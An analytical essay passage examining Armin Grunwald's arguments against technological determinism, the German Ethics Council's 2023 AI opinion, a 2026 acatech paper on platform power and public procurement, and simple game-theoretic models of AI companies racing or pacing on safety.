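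Grunwald names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, together with Kurzweil, as a source of the "Great Singularity", in which AI seizes power and people become extras. Shortly afterwards he says that, from the eschatological point of view, the end of humanity would be a cause for joy. A listener would probably have concluded that Bostrom would be glad of it, though Grunwald never says so outright.

That is unfair to Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014), subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, is mostly about how a machine far more capable than people could destroy them and how its makers might prevent this. He avoids the word "singularity" in the book because of its utopian associations. He helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, so his name belongs in a discussion of enhancement, but on superintelligence he is much closer to Christiano than to anyone who would celebrate it.

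Kurzweil is a better example, though he expects people to merge with their machines more than to be replaced by them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988), would have suited the argument best. Grunwald is more careful in his reply to Floridi, saying only that Bostrom and Kurzweil, each in his own way, look at "the end of humanity as we know it".

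### Disruptions that build up slowly

Grunwald also issues dark warnings. His 2024 article describes what he calls gradual disruption, damage that builds up unnoticed until something stable suddenly breaks, as the V-belt in an old car wears for years and then snaps. Cash is one of his examples. Paying by card began as an extra option, but if it drives out cash, it becomes compulsory, and nobody can buy anything when the network fails. He thinks modern societies probably became completely dependent on many digital systems long ago.

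He calls these dangers "no more than possibilities" and describes them so that people can still shape what happens. Christiano's warning has the same purpose, so Grunwald can hardly object to that kind of warning. Unlike Christiano, Grunwald deliberately leaves out probabilities. This keeps him from claiming knowledge he doesn't have, but it also makes his warning harder to act on. He admits as much when he writes that a mere suspicion cannot justify a high priority, and asks how much evidence a government needs before it spends money or limits freedoms. Christiano's 10% is one man's judgment, but a government can compare it with other risks.

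Two of the dangers in the article concern the openness of the future. AI systems learn from past data, so a society that relies on their predictions may impose old patterns on the future and stop imagining alternatives. This is plausible for credit scores, since a person who is refused a loan because of a low score can't prove the score wrong by repaying it, but it goes too far as a general claim about AI. People also learn from the past and still have new ideas, and some game-playing systems learned mainly by playing against themselves.

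The other danger is that competition will leave no time for reflection, because a company or country that stops to think will fall behind. Grunwald calls this "innovation-oriented fatalism". It differs from the belief that technology obeys laws of nature, since a manager can know that people write the software and still conclude that stopping would be ruinous. Correcting the manager's picture of technology would not change that conclusion.

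He also describes gradual disruption as an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, since nobody knows enough to act before the break and afterwards it is too late. This is more pessimistic than his reply to Collingridge in the 2026 interview, but one of his own examples of gradual disruption, climate change, supports the less pessimistic view. He notes that the evidence has kept growing over forty years, so governments had plenty of time in which they knew a lot and could have done more.

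### What the German Ethics Council said

On 20 March 2023 the German Ethics Council published an opinion on AI that the president of the Bundestag had requested in 2020. Grunwald was in the working group that drafted it, but the opinion represents the whole Council's position, and its criticism of determinism is milder than his.

The German Ethics Council's *Mensch und Maschine* (section 4.2) describes determinism as the view that individual devices serve human purposes while technology as a whole follows a dynamic that people can hardly influence. It adds that defenders of this view often name economic competition between companies and between states as the driver. This is a stronger position than the one Grunwald rejects in his lecture, where he denies that a "mysterious" force drives progress and points to human interests instead. Competition is not mysterious and consists of human interests,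 so a determinist of this kind can accept everything Grunwald says about the people who write the code.

The Council then sets out social constructivism, making the same points about the makers of digitalization and their interests that Grunwald makes under his own name. He presents these points as plain facts that others overlook, whereas the Council presents them as one of two partial views. It judges that neither determinism nor constructivism is false, but that both are too simple and become inaccurate when treated as the whole truth.

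They prefer to speak of co-evolution, in which technology and society keep changing each other. Planners design a transport network with the economy, residents and the environment in mind, but the finished network influences where people live and companies settle. The Council also draws on the philosopher Christoph Hubig's idea that technology as a whole has become a "second nature". People who grew up with it tend to see a problem of security or communication as a technical problem first. If so, older technology has already influenced the choices that constructivists point to.

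The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) concludes in its English summary that human action is "neither completely autonomous nor completely socially or technically determined". Hardly anyone would disagree, but a parliament cannot do much with this conclusion until someone says how strong each influence is in a particular case. The Council partly does this by asking whether handing tasks to AI in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration gives people more options or fewer. The answer can differ from person to person. For example, software that scores welfare applicants may help the official who decides but give the applicant less chance to explain.

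The Council is less convincing on path dependence. Its members say that once people are so used to a convenient technology that they can hardly imagine life without it, talk of practical necessity only makes it seem that there is no alternative. But after enough years, there may really be none. Someone who needs a smartphone to take part in ordinary life has no alternative to getting one, even though society could once have arranged things differently.

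Grunwald comments on the opinion in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023). He rejects both "cultivating utopian expectations" and "fearing the demise of humans", and asks for careful ethical judgment of each application in its own circumstances. This works well for a diagnostic program in a hospital, where one can ask who benefits and who checks the result. It works less well for the danger Christiano describes, which comes from how capable the underlying systems are and how fast they improve. A government could approve every application for good reasons without ever considering that danger.

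## Who can shape AI: company power, competition and dependence

Grunwald argues that people make digital technology, but this leaves open how many of them have any real say in it. He took up this question with eight co-authors in an April 2026 discussion paper for acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation* (Neuberger, Bimmer et al.) asks how a democratic society can shape digital technology for the common good when a few companies already do most of the shaping. The nine authors share responsibility for the text, so none of it counts as Grunwald's view alone, although some passages follow his earlier work closely.

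### Many makers, few with influence

The paper repeats that digitalization does not happen by itself. People are "(noch) immer" involved in making it, a German phrase that means "still" with the bracketed word and "always" without it. The paper's list of these people is longer than the one Grunwald gave in 2018. It includes hackers, as well as ordinary users, who influence digitalization through what they pass on via platforms.

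Politicians and managers often say that society must get "fit" for digitalization. Neuberger and colleagues call this slogan technological determinism because it reduces shaping technology to adapting to it and treats everyone as driven by events. People then stop questioning the companies that drive digitalization. The charge is a little harsh, because the slogan is determinist only when adapting is the whole policy. Someone can want workers to learn new skills without thinking technology is unstoppable, and the paper itself recommends early retraining and lifelong learning.

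The authors concede that a few large companies, mostly in the United States and China, leave little room for anyone who wants to build digital technology based on other values, and that most users can only adapt. They write that the history of digitalization does not determine what comes next, but that developing and introducing real alternatives now takes immense effort.

Part of the reason is that people who use a platform usually hand over data, which the operator uses to improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. It is also hard to leave a platform once everyone else is on it. The operator seldom has to give orders, because it arranges what people see and which actions are easy, using rules that few users know. Platforms give people new ways to act together, which is what Hannah Arendt meant by power, but they also give operators power in Max Weber's sense, the chance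 to get their way against resistance.

This means that using the "space of possibilities" that Grunwald described in 2018 takes effort. An option that takes immense effort may be open to the European Union but not to a small town, so it makes little sense to ask whether the future is open without asking for whom. Neuberger and colleagues recognize this problem and warn against speaking grandly of "the" shaping of digitalization, because the phrase hides who is doing it and with what aims.

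Grunwald's chapter "Who decides on technology development?" appeared in 2025 in *Technology and Equality*, edited by Sven Ove Hansson and Colleen Murphy. Neuberger and colleagues cite it where they count laws among the means of shaping technology. Their examples are the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act, which can also influence what companies do outside Europe. They cite the fourth edition of his textbook, *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025), where they argue that neither naive euphoria nor fear should determine how people deal with new technology.

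Grunwald (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies his idea of gradual disruption to the spread of AI. Dependence on a few suppliers can build up in the same unnoticed way. For example, an office might buy one program, then a second that works with the first, and after ten years be unable to leave the supplier, though nobody chose to become dependent on it.

### Buying, enforcing and building

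The most practical proposals in the acatech paper concern how the state buys software. German courts and authorities rarely have their own software, so they buy it and could attach conditions to the purchase. Neuberger and colleagues want them to prefer European suppliers and open-source software, and want data protection and security to be central criteria in procurement law. They say German authorities have so far hardly considered their dependence on suppliers, except in the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

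Some German courts already use AI. OLGA sorts cases into groups, and FraUKe assists with decisions at the local court in Frankfurt. But the German states have not coordinated these projects, and their legal basis is in dispute. Meanwhile, large law firms can order custom AI systems, which courts usually do not do. If this continues, AI will save work mainly for these firms rather than for the courts. The paper proposes tools built on German law and German data that all parties to a case would use. This is shaping technology in Grunwald's sense, and the state can do it without any company's permission because it controls its own courts.

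Other proposals are aimed at the companies. The EU should enforce its laws on platforms and AI without softening them. Germany should limit the platforms' power over public opinion, since its media treaty still sets such limits only for national television. The proposals also include a European media platform as an alternative to the commercial ones, and an independent scientific body that would report publicly on progress.

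When the paper appeared, the EU was already discussing a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, which the authors regarded as an attempt to weaken the rules. The part on AI came into force in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the authors, the Act classifies AI used in courts as high-risk. The postponement is a setback for their program but not evidence for determinism, because a legislature decided on it.

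Neuberger and colleagues are pessimistic about Europe's chances. They think Germany and Europe are far from having the money, technology, education and staff they need, and that resistance will also come from authoritarian parties inside Europe. They suggest a coalition of countries that share values, and consider Canada a more reliable partner than Hungary under Viktor Orbán. They want other countries to depend on Europe too. They do not want Europe to cut itself off, because that could make it poorer.

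They add that the opportunity will soon pass. This is rather close to the slogan about getting fit, because it implies that Europe must hurry to build AI now that others have. They could reply that they want to build something different, and they criticize people who justify faster digitalization only by the fear of falling behind. But a European AI company would face the same competitors as everyone else, and unless something held it back, it would join the same race.

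### Racing because the others race

Neuberger and colleagues write that shaping in such races sometimes has features that are absurd in terms of game theory. Actors do something because the others do it, and the others presumably do it for the same reason. Neuberger and colleagues call this adaptation in disguise.

The reasoning can be sound even if the result is absurd, as two invented games illustrate. In both, two AI companies each choose whether to race, releasing models as fast as they can, or to pace themselves and take more time over safety. The payoffs shown are for the row firm, the one named first in each row, and the rival faces the same payoffs from its own side. Higher numbers are better.

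| Choices | Game A | Game B | Game B with a penalty of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm paces, rival paces | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Firm races, rival paces | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Firm races, rival races | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Firm paces, rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Game A, each company does best if both pace. But a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, which yields 2 instead of 1, so both can get stuck in a race that neither wants. If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it can expect 1 + 3*p* from pacing and 2 + *p* from racing, so pacing is better once *p* is above one half. The race can end if both companies come to believe that the other is likely to pace, and once both are pacing, neither has a reason to race again.

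In Game B, each company does better by 1 if it races, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. They may understand this and still race. A penalty of 2 for racing makes pacing better by 1, whatever the rival does. If both companies then pace, neither incurs the penalty, but it has to stay in force because the companies would race again without it.

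Even in Game A, each company has to change what it believes about its rival. A manager can reject determinism, expect the other company to race anyway, and race too. Grunwald's criticism helps if each company expects the other to race because it believes the other sees the race as inevitable. Each then has to give up the idea that the race is inevitable and show the other that it has, for instance by letting outside inspectors check what it is training.

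Outsiders cannot easily tell which game real companies are playing. A company's public appeal for everyone to slow down is not evidence for Game A, because a company in Game B would also prefer both companies pacing to both racing. Its behavior once it is confident that its rivals are pacing would be better evidence.

Real companies also compete repeatedly. In Game B, a company could threaten to race forever if its rival races once. With these payoffs, the threat deters racing if both companies value the next round at least half as much as the current one. It fails if a single win could settle the contest for good, as some people expect with highly capable AI. The table also covers only the two companies. Even if both gained most from racing, the public might still have good reasons to stop them.

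### When a binding rule is needed

Exposing determinism is enough when someone could act alone and holds back only because they wrongly believe it would be useless. For example, a court administration that renews a software contract because it assumes there is no other supplier only needs to learn that one exists. Exposing determinism can also be enough in a race like Game A, if the companies can see that their rivals have changed their minds. But if each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, they need a binding rule or something that works like one. Grunwald's argument is still useful there for persuading legislators, who will not pass such a rule if they think regulation is hopeless.

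When nobody knows which game is being played, a rule is the safer choice, because the same penalty also makes pacing the better option in Game A. This assumes that the public needs pacing and that a regulator can tell pacing from racing.

Grunwald thinks that voluntary, scattered reflection on values and responsibility can complement democratic decisions but cannot replace them. In the interview with Grunwald and Frigo, he suggests that responsible innovation became popular partly because the market-friendly politics of the 1980s and 1990s had weakened democratic institutions and left a gap in legitimacy.

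He also points out that no global body observes technology as a whole and has a mandate to act. Game B shows why this matters when a law binds only one of the two companies. That company now paces and gets 1, while its rival races and gets 4. Without the law, both would have got 2. The regulated company therefore has a legitimate grievance, and its government will hear that the law only helps foreign competitors. A jurisdiction with a large market can avoid some of this by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU tries to do.

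The penalty must also be credible. According to Neuberger and colleagues, the few dominant technology companies often refuse to meet the EU's legal requirements. If a company in Game B expects to face the penalty of 2 only half the time, the expected penalty is 1, which exactly cancels the gain from racing. If it expects to face the penalty less often, racing is worthwhile again.

Dependence makes enforcement harder. A government whose offices run on a company's cloud service will hesitate to fine that company heavily, much like Grunwald's master, who has to keep the servant content. Being able to change suppliers would leave the government freer to enforce its laws. This seems the best argument for the paper's proposals on public purchasing, stronger than its appeal to European values.

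### Human makers in late 2026

In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the argument that people can shape AI because they make it depends on people still directing the work. This test of the argument is not Grunwald's own.

How much this human direction matters depends on what people actually do. An engineer who redesigns a training method and one who approves a change after a quick look both direct the work in some sense. Grunwald says in the interview that AI does not seize control, and that people hand over their own decisions when they simply trust its results. This describes the hasty approval well. But a laboratory that insists on careful review may fall behind one that does not, so handing over decisions can be a rational response to competition as well as a lack of courage.

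Neuberger and colleagues offer a more useful test than who wrote the code. They would call a system autonomous only if it could set its own goals and regulate its own behavior, and they want people to set the goals of such systems and be able to check that the systems keep to them. Checking is harder, because a laboratory can give a system a goal without knowing what the system has learned to pursue. They say only that AI agents and artificial general intelligence could bring developments that hardly anyone can yet assess, and they make no specific proposal for them.

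People also still decide when to train a model. A laboratory could, for example, put off training its next model by six weeks to work on security, which would hardly be possible if technology followed a timetable of its own.

However, such a delay might change very little, because dangerous capabilities could arrive almost as early if the other laboratories kept to their schedules. Even so, six weeks of security work could be worth having.

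The argument is weakest where it infers that humans control the technology from the fact that they make it. The laboratory's managers are free to wait, but they have no power over other companies' schedules. In both games, a company that paces while its rival races gets 1, when it could have had 2 by racing. A company might still wait because it expects others to follow, cares about something the payoffs leave out, or thinks it would lose little by waiting six weeks. Whatever its reason, its choice alone would not steer the whole field. Steering the field may still be possible, since a rule that imposed the same delay on every laboratory could move the date.
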